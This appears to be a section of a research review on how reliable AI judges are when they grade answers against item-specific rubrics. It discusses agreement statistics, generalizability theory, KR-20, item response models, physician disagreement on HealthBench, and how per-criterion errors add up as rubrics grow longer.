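Rao and Callison-Burch provide one of the larger sets of paired verdicts on item-specific rubrics. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, graded reports from three research systems on 65 questions about AI, using rubrics with 931 criteria in total. The judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, about twice the rate for those that asked for a list or for depth. This comparison included no human verdicts, so it can't show which judge was right.

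Gemini gave all three systems higher scores than Claude did, but the two judges ranked them in the same order. The gap between the top two systems was statistically significant when Claude graded (p = 0.003) but not when Gemini did (p = 0.22). A developer could not have predicted from a kappa of 0.53 that the judges would agree on the ranking but differ on whether that gap was significant.

### Consistency without accuracy

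Another common check is to run the judge twice on the same answers. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B were almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs (above 0.95). Yet Gemini chose the answer in one of the two positions about 63% of the time, and Qwen about 69%, when order should not have mattered. A judge that grades one answer at a time can't have this kind of position bias, but it can be just as consistently lenient.

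Repeating one prompt with one model also tests very little, because the result applies only to that prompt and that model (*How many prompts, models, and runs?*, 2026). The repeats may not even measure the judge's random variation if earlier replies are reused. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that the service passing requests to the judges had stored their earlier replies and returned exact copies for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges' random variation look like zero.

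Using several different AI judges is a stronger check, but it misses mistakes that they share. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* shows why no statistic can recover these from the verdicts alone, because systems that all make the same error on a filing give the same outputs as they would if that answer were correct. A statistical model that infers accuracy from patterns of agreement rated all four systems highly. When all four found no covenant threshold in a filing, the model put the chance that the filing contained one below 1 in 10,000.

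### Generalizability theory

A developer usually cares less about single verdicts than about whether a model's average score would hold up with other judges and other items. Generalizability theory, which Shavelson and colleagues used to show that tasks mattered more than raters in human tests, can estimate this. Brennan (2000), in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, sets out the formula for people doing tasks. With AI models in place of people, items in place of tasks, and every judge grading every model on every item, it becomes

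reliability = V(model) ÷ [V(model) + V(model × item)/I + V(model × judge)/J + V(residual)/(I × J)]

where V is a variance, I is the number of items and J is the number of judges. V(model) is the variance in the models' true average quality. V(model × item) is large when some models do relatively well on some items and badly on others. V(model × judge) is large when judges favor different models. The residual contains everything else, including random variation between runs.

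In an invented example, the variances are 4 for model, 12 for model × item, 1 for model × judge and 8 for the residual. With one judge and 10 items, the error variance is 12/10 + 1/1 + 8/10 = 3, so reliability is 4 ÷ (4 + 3) = 0.57.

| Judges | Items | Gradings per model | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 3.0 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 2.1 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
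| 1 | 40 | 40 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 1.3 | 0.75 |

With 20 gradings, doubling the judges helps about as much as doubling the items. With 40, two judges grading 20 items each are slightly more reliable than one judge grading 40. Adding items reduces every source of error except disagreement between judges about models, so a single judge's reliability here cannot exceed 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.80.

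The cost of each option also matters. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that with AI graders, adding items, prompt wordings or repeats only takes more requests. Adding items takes more than that when each one needs its own rubric. A physician needed 8 to 16 hours to write each ClinConsensus case, and at that rate a second judge costs far less than more cases.

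Anand measured this ceiling using about 350,000 judgments of 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt set-ups). The judges scored each answer from 0 to 5 under one generic rubric. With six current judge models, the ceiling for a single judge was 0.80 on MT-Bench, 0.83 on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.92 on Arena-Hard. When Anand added three more judges, including an old model and a deliberately weak one, the MT-Bench ceiling fell to 0.60. So a reliability coefficient means little unless the report states which judges it covers.

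The grading instructions also affected the ceiling, which rose from 0.62 to 0.80 on matched MT-Bench material when the benchmark's own instructions replaced the generic rubric. The new instructions had a different template, a ten-point scale, and reference answers for math, reasoning and coding questions. Item-specific rubrics might also raise the ceiling, since they, like reference answers, give the judge information about a particular item. But Anand made all three changes at once and did not test rubrics written for each question.

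The coefficient also depends on how much the models differ. If the variance of the models' true scores in the invented example were 1 instead of 4, reliability with one judge and 10 items would fall from 0.57 to 0.25 without any change in the judge. Anand therefore prefers to report the smallest difference between two models that the design can reliably detect, 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). In the example, this is 4.8 points with one judge and 10 items, and still 3.4 points with 40 items, although the models' true scores have a standard deviation of only 2.

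### What counts as error

The formula above treats the judges as a sample from a larger pool. A benchmark with one official judge could instead treat that judge as fixed, so that its preferences among models count as part of what the benchmark measures. With the same data, the coefficient for one judge and 10 items then rises from 0.57 to (4 + 1) ÷ 7 = 0.71. The higher figure supports only the claim that the models would score similarly on other items with the same judge.

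The same choice arises for tasks, where it can make a much larger difference. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had two trained humans and seven AI models grade 120 pieces of Chinese writing by 30 students. With the task treated as fixed, the average correlation between two AI raters on the email tasks was about 0.65. The estimate of how well one AI rater's score on one email would generalize to other emails and other raters was 0.29. For human raters, the two figures were 0.85 and 0.54. Reporting only the correlation between raters hides this drop.

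Reliability across both kinds of task was 0.81 for the humans and 0.71 for the AI models, with two raters and two tasks of each kind. This comparison is probably unfair to current AI judges. The seven models ranged from GPT-3.5 to o1, and such a mixed panel will disagree more than a panel of models with similar ability, as Anand's weaker judges did. The variance estimates are also rough, because the study had only 30 students and two human raters.

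Differences in overall strictness matter only when a developer compares scores with a fixed pass mark or across different items or judges. For those cases Brennan gives a dependability coefficient, which adds the variances for item difficulty, judge strictness and their interaction to the error. It is never higher than the coefficient above.

### Item difficulty and rubric strictness

When each question has only one rubric, adding more judges cannot separate the question's difficulty from the rubric's strictness. Suppose models average 35% on one medical question and 70% on another. The first question may be harder, or its rubric's author may have demanded more obscure details. The variance attributed to items includes both effects.

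The model × item variance has the same problem, which affects rankings. A model may do unusually well on an item because it is strong in the subject, or because its style happens to match what that rubric's author chose to reward.

Rasch models, a family of statistical models from educational testing, can separate difficulty from strictness when the same criteria apply to every answer. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses one for summaries, in which the log-odds of getting one score rather than the score just below it are

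summary quality − rater severity − dimension severity − threshold for that score

Every rater scored the summaries on the same dimensions, so the model can estimate how hard it is to score well on each dimension. *Rating the Raters* (2026) does the same with ten survey questions about hate speech. A criterion that appears in only one rubric does not link its item to others in the model.

To link score differences to the rubric, a developer could have two people independently write rubrics for the same sample of items. If an item's scores change a lot with the rubric, the rubric is the cause. This doubles the writing, but only for the sample.

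### Zhu's test of KR-20

The clearest warning about reliability statistics for item-specific rubrics comes from Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Its main subject is KR-20, an old statistic for tests with right-or-wrong questions. Any team with a checklist and an AI judge can calculate it, because it needs no human labels and only one run:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) ÷ variance of total scores)

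K is the number of criteria and pⱼ is the share of answers that meet criterion j. KR-20 is about zero if meeting one criterion is unrelated to meeting another. It rises towards 1 as total scores spread out, which happens when good answers meet most criteria and bad answers meet few.

Zhu built 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each question with its own ten-criterion checklist. Each answer contained a random selection of the sentences that satisfied its checklist. Zhu often replaced the omitted sentences with similar ones that did not satisfy the criteria. Zhu therefore knew the correct verdict on every criterion without relying on human graders. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and returned usable verdicts for 180 of them, covering 13 questions.

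KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free ones, so the low value doesn't show that the judge was unreliable. The judge was wrong on 4.72% of verdicts. The two KR-20 values are so close partly by luck. Independent errors would have lowered KR-20 to 0.470 on average, but the judge's errors clustered within answers, which kept it higher.

Zhu then simulated different sets of answers while holding the error rate at 4.72%. KR-20 was 0.01 when every answer had the same chance of meeting each criterion, and 0.68 when that chance varied from 10% to 90% between answers. In another pair of simulations, judges with error rates of 10% and 20% had almost the same KR-20 (0.451 and 0.457) because the less accurate judge graded a more varied set of answers.

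KR-20 also suits item-specific rubrics poorly because it assumes that everyone answers the same questions, as on an ordinary test. In Zhu's data, "criterion 1" is a different criterion for each science question, so the calculation pools unrelated requirements that share only a position in their lists. A good rubric that checks ten separate facts can also have a low KR-20 if knowing one fact doesn't predict knowing another.

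Two statistics for pass/fail decisions did no better. With a pass mark of five criteria, the judge's decision was correct for 92.8% of the answers with usable verdicts. The judge scored 0.60 on a dependability index for pass marks, while the error-free verdicts scored 0.54, so the index ranked the judge above a perfect grader. The Livingston–Lewis method also ranked the judge higher, at 0.81 against 0.78. This method treats the ten criteria as a sample from a larger pool and estimates whether a pass would hold with a different sample, which can be useful to know but doesn't measure the judge's accuracy.

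The error rates were much more informative. The judge credited 10.4% of the criteria that an answer did not meet and rejected only 0.1% of those it did meet. For example, it credited an answer about refrigerators for mentioning an expansion valve, which the answer never mentioned. Nearly all of these errors raise the total score, so they don't cancel out. Five of the 130 criteria accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so the rubric's author can start by rewriting those five.

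Zhu recommends that anyone who publishes a reliability figure for a judge report the following:

- the number of criteria, answers and questions, the spread of the correct total scores, and the average correlation between criteria
- every reliability coefficient next to its value on error-free verdicts
- the dependability index under its own name, without comparing it to an accuracy
- the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates, overall and for each criterion, with margins of error that allow for several answers sharing a question

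Only the error rates describe the judge directly. Calculating them requires correct verdicts, but a labeled subset of the answers is enough.

The mathematical point about KR-20 doesn't depend on which judge Zhu used, but the error rates do. They come from one run of one model, on answers that repeat the wording of the criteria, which probably makes the task easier than grading real prose. Counting the 30 answers without usable verdicts as wrong decisions also lowers accuracy at the five-criterion pass mark from 92.8% to 79.5%.

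### Item response models of AI judges

Item response theory, the branch of test statistics that includes Rasch models, estimates a hidden quality for each answer along with the properties of the instrument that measures it. Choi, Park and colleagues applied it to seven AI judges in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026). They gave each judge the original grading prompt and three lightly altered versions, with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. Their model holds an answer's quality constant across prompt versions but gives each version its own score thresholds and sensitivity to quality.

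Choi and colleagues calculate two figures from this. Prompt consistency measures how much the link between scores and estimated quality changes with the prompt's wording, and lower values are better. Marginal reliability is the variance in estimated quality across answers, divided by that variance plus the uncertainty of the estimates. They treat a marginal reliability above 0.7 as acceptable and write that low reliability suggests a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge."

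Zhu objects that this figure, like KR-20, depends on the answers being graded. If the answers are of similar quality, the variance between them is small and the ratio falls, however good the judge is. Zhu accepts that varying the prompt reveals something about the judge, but does not accept that a fixed threshold of 0.7 does.

Choi and colleagues' own results support the objection. All seven judges scored between 0.34 and 0.53 for reliability when rating whether dialogue replies were understandable, yet most of them exceeded 0.8 when rating the coherence of the same dialogues. It is more likely that nearly all the replies were understandable, or that the yes/no scale carried too little information, than that seven models from four families all cannot recognize an understandable sentence. The scale clearly mattered for naturalness, where GPT-4o's reliability rose from 0.57 to 0.95 when the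 researchers replaced a three-point scale with a five-point one.

High marginal reliability can be just as misleading. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.92 to 0.94 when grading images, but its prompt consistency was among the worst in the study. The prompt test is the more useful half of the method for choosing a judge. It is also somewhat relevant to rubrics, because more detailed instructions usually made judges less sensitive to wording. For naturalness, GPT-4o's sensitivity fell from 0.28 to 0.10, although Llama 4 Scout's rose from 0.33 to 0.44.

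Zhu proposes a similar test for checklists, in which the judge grades the same answers under several paraphrases of its instructions while the criteria stay fixed. This can reveal sensitivity to wording that a repeat run would miss in a judge that always gives the same verdict to the same prompt. But three paraphrases are too few. In simulations of such a judge, reliability averaged 0.87, but most estimates from single studies fell between 0.67 and 0.99.

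## Do item-specific rubrics bring AI judges closer to human graders?

Item-specific rubrics probably bring AI judges closer to human graders on questions whose answers depend on particular facts. The best experiment changed only the rubric while keeping the same judge and answers, but its measure of answer quality was doubtful. The evidence is mixed for essays and other open-ended writing, and in one comparison AI judges came closest to human graders by giving a single overall grade.

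Many reports of high agreement don't address the question, because the judge and the experts use the same rubric. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, three legal experts scored model answers with the benchmark's rubrics. They agreed with the AI judge on 79% of verdicts on average, with a kappa of 0.59. The judge evidently applies the criteria much as lawyers do. But it might have done just as well with a vaguer rubric, and the criteria might leave out things a lawyer would care about. Answering the question requires grading the same answers under several rubrics and comparing the results with a standard independent of all of them.

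### The same answers under four rubrics

Dhole came closest to this, using pairs of answers to HealthBench questions. One answer in each pair was written by a physician and counted as good. For the bad answer, Dhole had a Qwen model answer the same question while following criteria taken from the rubrics of other, randomly chosen questions. Judges of several sizes, also from the Qwen family, then scored both answers under four conditions:

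- no rubric, so the judge gave a single score
- five broad criteria for every question (accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following)
- 37 narrower criteria, each shared by many questions
- the physicians' rubric for that particular question

Under the three rubrics, the judge graded one criterion at a time, and Dhole calculated the score with HealthBench's formula. A judge got a pair right if it scored the physician's answer higher.

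The item-specific rubrics consistently gave the highest accuracy. Using the 37 shared criteria was also more accurate than using no rubric, but Dhole does not claim this for the five broad criteria. Coarser criteria left many ties.

Some of this advantage arises because a tie counts as a failure and short lists produce more ties. If a judge tossed a coin for each of five equally weighted criteria, two answers would tie 25% of the time and the judge would get 38% of pairs right. With eleven criteria, the median in HealthBench, ties would fall to 17% and accuracy would rise to 42%, even though the judge would still be guessing. Weighting the criteria unequally would reduce ties further.

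A more important limitation is that Dhole made the bad answers by having a model follow another question's rubric. Such an answer can still be clear and polite, so its main fault may be that it lacks what this question calls for. An item-specific rubric is good at catching that fault, while a criterion about communication quality will miss it. Ordinary pairs of answers often differ in other ways. For example, both may cover the main points, but one may add an error that no criterion mentions. The test therefore favors item-specific rubrics, and their advantage on ordinary answers could be much smaller.

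### Were the physicians' answers really better?

Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, repeated the comparison of physicians' answers with deliberately poor ones. They sampled 105 HealthBench questions, 92 of which had a physician's answer, and used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge. The physician's answer scored higher under the expert rubrics only about 60% of the time. Skalnes and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that physicians' answers can serve as a gold standard.

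The result is a serious problem for Dhole's test. If the physician's answer is always better and the rubric works, the figure should be close to 100%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the true figure could be as low as 50%. The method may make the result look worse than it is. Ties again counted as failures, so the physicians' answers lost outright in at most 40% of pairs. Skalnes and colleagues also weighted every criterion equally, whereas HealthBench's points allow one dangerous recommendation to outweigh several small omissions.

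The answers seem more likely to be at fault than the rubrics. In Dhole's data, the physicians' answers earned only 37% of the available points on average, and Dhole acknowledges that they are not necessarily perfect by HealthBench's standard. The poor answers also had fairly mild flaws. When Skalnes and colleagues applied the same procedure to answers from a range of models, scores on the expert rubrics fell by about 10% for larger models and 20% for smaller ones, with a largest drop of 37%. Many pairs probably consisted of a physician's answer with large gaps and a thorough model answer missing a few points.

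Dhole's ranking of the four conditions is still partly informative because all four used the same pairs. But if the "good" answer was the worse one in a third of the pairs, a perfect judge would be scored correct on only two-thirds of them, and a judge could score higher using a rubric that favors whatever physicians tend to write. The experiment supports item-specific rubrics but doesn't show how much they help. A better version would ask doctors to choose between the two answers without seeing any rubric, then check which rubric leads the judge to the same choices.

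### Comparisons with human preferences

In *Generating and Refining Dynamic Evaluation Rubrics for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wang and Blanco (2026) compared their method's results with human judgments. In their method, a model writes rubrics for a whole dataset and for each item, without reference answers or expert criteria. When people had chosen between two answers, the method matched their choice 77% of the time on the BiGGen benchmark, 72% on AlpacaEval and 84% on MT-Bench. On HelpSteer2, where people had rated answers one at a time, the method's scores had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the human ratings.

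These figures describe the method as a whole, so they don't show how much the item-level rubrics added to the dataset-level ones. They also provide little evidence about expert-written rubrics, which can be much better than a model's. Chen and colleagues report that replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised judges' accuracy by an average of 27% on 1,147 difficult pairs. Having a model write a checklist for each prompt is not new. Skalnes and colleagues describe TICK, a 2024 method by Cook and colleagues that used such checklists to grade and revise answers.

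*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) compared grading with a list of the legal issues in a particular case to grading on a general scale from 0 to 10. AI judges using the scale also received the full text of the court's judgment, so they had the relevant facts and lacked only guidance on which of them an answer should cover. The paper argues that the case-specific list makes scores more consistent across AI judges. But greater consistency doesn't necessarily bring AI judges closer to human graders. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the wording of rubrics made AI judges agree more with one another but not with human graders.

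### One overall grade or several

Research on essay scoring has much larger sets of human grades, but the rubrics are generic, with the same criteria for every essay. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open-weight models on three such datasets. The judge saw either just the scale and the names of any traits to be scored, such as "grammar", or those plus the full rubric, which describes each level. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B, which agreed best with the human scores. Agreement is measured by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for ordered scales that penalizes large differences more than small ones.

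| Dataset | What the judge scored | Agreement without the full rubric | Agreement with the full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | one overall grade | 0.533 | 0.601 |
| DREsS | three traits | 0.414 | 0.394 |
| ELLIPSE | six traits | 0.321 | 0.235 |

Agreement was highest for the single overall grade, but the datasets also differ in other ways. ASAP 2.0 contains essays by American school students, graded on a six-point scale, while the other two contain essays by learners of English, graded on a scale with nine steps. Part of the gap could come from the essays, the scales or the human graders.

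Comparing the last two columns is fairer, because the judge and essays are the same in both. The full rubric improved agreement on the overall grade for all five models. For Llama 3.1 70B, it reduced the average underscoring from 0.39 points to 0.05. On separate traits, however, the full rubric lowered agreement in seven of the ten combinations of model and dataset, raised it in two and left it unchanged in one. So a generic rubric can be better than none, but describing each trait at length often didn't help.

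One possible reason is that the descriptions don't tell a judge exactly where human graders draw the line between levels. *Rulers* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch with human standards among three recurrent failures of AI judges that use rubrics. In Kucia and colleagues' study, the judges were consistently too harsh on traits such as grammar and conventions. A consistent bias like this is fairly easy to correct, and Kucia and colleagues suggest estimating it from a small set of human-graded essays and adjusting the scores.

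Scoring each criterion separately may also help less than one would expect. Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, had three AI models score 141 literature reviews on nine criteria. Graduate students had written the reviews in English as a second language, and human experts had scored them on the same criteria. The models tended to agree with the experts only slightly more when they scored each criterion in a separate request than when they scored all nine at once.

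How closely the models matched the experts depended more on the criterion itself. They came relatively close on the choice of sources, citation, grammar and vocabulary. They did worst on the use of connecting words, where they were consistently more than a point away from the experts' scores on a ten-point scale. The experts almost always agreed with one another more than with the models, so human disagreement alone doesn't explain the gap. All three models date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

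Added guidance seems to help AI judges more with short factual answers than with essays. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) reviews two studies that varied the guidance. Frohn and colleagues had 11 models grade short answers in mathematics and English, first with only the question, then with grading criteria, and then with examples. The more information the models had, the more reliable their grades were. Yoshida tested three versions of a rubric on essays by learners of English. Three of the four models agreed more with human grades when the rubric was more detailed, but the differences were small and not statistically significant.

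In their own study, Baumartz and colleagues tested whether an AI judge could replace one member of a group of human graders. They used 631 German answers from economics and medical education, with 103 criteria and two to five human graders. With the best combination of model and prompt, replacing a human left the group's agreement unchanged or improved it on 91 of the criteria. A second test compared the judge's agreement with the remaining humans to the replaced human's agreement with them, and AI judges passed it on 90 criteria.

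The result is encouraging, but the researchers picked the best from 523 prompt configurations tried across 15 models, and a search that wide will turn up some that match these particular graders partly by luck. A university that had to choose one configuration in advance should expect it to succeed on fewer criteria. The standard also depends on how well the human graders agree with each other. If they agree poorly on a criterion, replacing one of them with an AI can't lower agreement much. Baumartz and colleagues say that AI grades still need to be checked against human ones.

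### How much agreement is possible?

When experts disagree about an answer, no judge can agree with all of them. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on the benchmark's shared criteria. The physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of verdicts and disagreed with each other on 22.5% of answer-criterion pairs.

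These two percentages explain the modest agreement scores reported for HealthBench. Two graders who each mark 77% of criteria as met and disagree on 22.5% would have a macro-F1 of 0.68, almost exactly what Agnoli and colleagues found for the physicians. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 against the physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the scores are limited mainly by the physicians' disagreement, not by the judge.

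That may be right, but the ceiling could be higher than the rate at which physicians agree with one another. Suppose physicians all agree on 55% of cases and split evenly on the other 45%. Two physicians would then disagree on 22.5% of cases, and the best judge would match any one physician only 77.5% of the time. Suppose instead that on every case about 13% of physicians take the minority view. Two physicians would still disagree on 22.5% of cases, but a judge that always sided with the majority would match any one of them 87% of the time. The data can't show which possibility is closer to the truth, because 94% of cases had exactly two graders and no physician graded the same case twice. GPT-4.1 could therefore be at the ceiling or well below it.

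Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the source of the disagreement. Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. They attribute the remaining 81.8% to how physicians respond to particular cases and to random variation in their judgment. This overstates the noise because their model had no term for the case, so the 81.8% also includes real differences between answers that both physicians recognized. A disagreement rate of 22.5% implies a variance within cases of about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. So roughly 60% of the variance is disagreement about the same case, and a little over 20% is differences between answers on which the physicians agreed.

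The clearest cause of disagreement they found was missing information. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the question was ambiguous or left out something relevant, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain and 13.4% when the medicine itself was unsettled. For instance, if a parent asks for a child's dose without giving the child's weight, one physician may accept a typical range while another insists that the answer should include a request for the weight. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Medical specialty didn't help explain it, and removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

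Borgohain and Mariathas infer that better rubrics alone won't raise the ceiling on agreement, since the criterion being graded explained at most 7% of the variation in disagreement. Their data can't support this for item-specific rubrics because the data cover only the 34 shared criteria. AI classifiers judged about 70% of the requirements in those criteria to be matters of value rather than fact or procedure. Physicians would presumably disagree less about whether an answer "states that a single dose is 500 mg".

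They might still disagree about whether that criterion belongs in the rubric, as the Dutch emergency doctors did about their checklist. The author of an item-specific rubric settles such questions in advance, so the graders don't have to. Agreement on verdicts can then rise even though experts are just as divided about what makes a good answer. To measure that disagreement, a developer would need several experts to write rubrics for the same question, or to grade the answers without a rubric.

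### Which questions benefit

The case for an item-specific rubric is strongest when a question has checkable facts that the judge may not know. Emirtekin and Özarslan studied university students' short answers and found that AI and human graders agreed more on criteria about facts and definitions than on those that required inference or an understanding of context (reviewed by Baumartz and colleagues). *Learning to judge* (2026) had models write and apply their own criteria, and found that the models' scoring became less reliable on factual, knowledge-heavy tasks. An expert's rubric can supply the missing knowledge on such tasks.

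Item-specific rubrics should help less as judges learn more. Any current judge can multiply 50 kg by 10 mg/kg, so a criterion stating that the answer is 500 mg adds little. It would add more if the right dose depended on a hospital's own protocol.

An expert's rubric can also convey marking conventions that a grader couldn't infer from subject knowledge alone. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) compared human-written and model-written rubrics for short school answers. In one dataset, the human-written rubrics were based on the number and variety of scientific questions a student posed, while the model-written ones were based on depth of understanding and particular biological concepts. On one of that dataset's test splits, scoring models did worse with the model-written rubrics in most settings.

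Specific criteria are riskier when a question has several good answers. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rubrics on Trial* that an item-specific rubric may reward an optional style or penalize a valid alternative strategy. If someone asks how to sleep better and the rubric gives points only for a fixed bedtime and less caffeine, an answer that helps the person deal with worry at night could be just as good but would score zero. With a broad criterion such as "gives practical advice suited to the person's situation", the judge could credit that answer, but the score would depend more on the judge's opinion.

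There is little evidence that item-specific criteria help with creative writing. *R2-Write* (2026) used both item-specific and general rubrics to grade stories and reports, and three human experts accepted about 90% of the AI judges' evaluations. But the experts saw each judge's scores and reasoning and only had to say whether they agreed, which is much easier than grading the piece themselves. The acceptance rate was also nearly the same for creative writing as for reports, so the experts may have been inclined to agree.

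Even a creative task usually has some requirements that a judge can check, such as a character or event the user asked for. *R2-Write* uses item-specific criteria to check for the information the prompt requires, and a separate general rubric to score the quality of the writing from 0 to 10. This seems sensible, because a story then doesn't lose points for departing from the plot the rubric's author expected.

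## When does a more detailed rubric add error?

Adding criteria to a rubric reduces the random part of an AI judge's error, but not errors that several criteria share or a general tendency to mark criteria as met. Detail can also make the judge less accurate on each criterion, for example when the judge must check a long list against a long text in one request, or when extra wording changes what a criterion requires.

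### How errors on single criteria combine

Suppose a rubric has K equally weighted criteria and an answer truly meets a share p of them. The judge wrongly credits an unmet criterion with probability f and wrongly rejects a met one with probability m. The judge's score, as a share of the criteria, is then too high on average by

bias = (1 − p) × f − p × m

K does not appear in this expression, so if the error rates stay the same, the judge inflates the score as much with a hundred criteria as with five.

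The error also varies around that average. Let v be the variance of the error on one criterion, averaged over the rubric, which is (1 − p) × f(1 − f) + p × m(1 − m). If the errors are independent, their sum has variance K × v. Dividing the sum by K to get a share divides its variance by K², so

variance = v ÷ K

Independence fails if, say, an answer's confident tone makes the judge generous on every criterion, or one misread sentence affects three of them. If each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance becomes

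variance = v × [r + (1 − r) ÷ K]

The second term shrinks as the rubric grows, but the first does not, so the variance can never fall below r × v.

Zhu's judge of short science answers provides realistic values for the formula. It accepted 10.4% of absent elements and rejected 0.1% of present ones. The answers with usable verdicts contained 5.51 of their 10 elements on average, so the expected excess is 4.49 × 0.104 − 5.51 × 0.001, or 0.46 elements. Zhu measured the same excess, but this doesn't independently confirm the formula because the error rates come from the same verdicts.

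The errors were also correlated. The number of errors per answer had a variance of 0.72, compared with 0.47 if they had been independent, and the average correlation between errors on two elements was 0.063. The table shows how even this small correlation affects scores from rubrics of different lengths, assuming that answers meet 55% of the criteria and that the error rates and correlation stay the same. All figures are percentage points of the score, and the spread is one standard deviation.

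| Criteria | Average excess | Spread if errors are independent | Spread with correlation 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| 40 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 5.5 |

Going from 10 criteria to 40 would halve the spread if the errors were independent, but with the small correlation between them, the spread falls by only a quarter.

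False credit also shrinks the gap between answers, as it does between models. At Zhu's rates, an answer that meets two of ten criteria gains 0.83 points on average and one that meets nine gains 0.10, so a true gap of 7 points shrinks to about 6.3. Wrongly marking a criterion with negative points as met lowers the score instead.

By the same algebra, adding a criterion with independent errors raises the score's variance only if the new criterion's error variance is more than about twice the average of the others. But it raises the bias whenever the judge is more lenient on the new criterion than on the existing ones. Adding "explains the reasoning clearly" to a rubric of plain facts may therefore make the score both steadier and more inflated. Unequal weights reduce the benefit of a longer rubric. The three positive criteria in the drug example, worth 8, 5 and 3 points, average out random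 errors only about as well as 2.6 equally weighted ones.

### How accurate are judges on one criterion?

The error rates depend heavily on what the judge has to read. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 cases in which a judge checks one criterion against one text. The text is a research report in 1,615 cases, averaging about 7,100 tokens (word fragments), and a log of a coding agent's work in the other 843, averaging 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people labeled every case independently, agreed on 90.4%, and settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

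Among 18 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best on the reports, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 did best on the coding logs, with 89.4%. These judges were about as accurate as the human annotators, who scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, though Peng and colleagues emphasize the noise that remains. Smaller models did much worse on the long logs. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, scored 88.1% on reports and 71.6% on logs. Rubrics in ordinary use are probably harder to apply than these, because the researchers first removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

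Judges erred mainly by crediting answers that met only part of a criterion or by demanding things the criterion did not require. In one case, the criterion required a coding assistant to avoid quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to reveal a secret key but cited the hidden rule as its reason. The judge detected the refusal and wrongly marked the criterion as met.

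Whether the errors were too strict or too lenient depended on the judge and the task. GPT-5.4 was too strict on coding logs and too lenient on reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern. A correction for leniency estimated on one kind of text may therefore make scores less accurate on another. Offering partial credit may also make judges more lenient. The judge in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) did well on right-or-wrong grading, but on a five-level scale it labeled many irrelevant answers "partially correct".

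*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures. It tests whether judges can tell if an answer followed one particular instruction. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on the easy part and 56.0% on the hard part, where guessing gives 50%. OpenAI's o3 had the best score on the hard part, at 84.8%.

These figures cover only disputed criteria. Pan and colleagues had four AI judges grade whole checklists and discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The judges then graded the remaining criteria again, with closer attention to each. Criteria that now got a unanimous verdict became the easy set. For the others, two more models read the judges' reasons, and the cases on which both models agreed became the hard set. One of these two models was o3, which probably raised its score. Human annotators agreed with 85% of a sample of the labels, so a judge that always matched the annotators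 would have scored about 85%.

### One criterion at a time or the whole list

Grading a long rubric in a single request can raise the error rate on every criterion. In Pan and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it graded one criterion per request and 70.4% when it graded the whole checklist at once. The figures for Qwen2.5-32B were 77.4% and 69.9%. Asking for reasons before the verdict added about 7 to 9 points in either format. However, the comparison is biased toward separate requests, because the benchmark contains only criteria on which whole-checklist grading had produced disagreement.

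Even so, the format can change a benchmark's results. Three judges graded the same model's answers on another instruction-following benchmark. Their scores ranged from 55% to 80% when they graded the whole checklist at once without reasoning, and from 62% to 74% when they graded each item in a separate request with reasoning.

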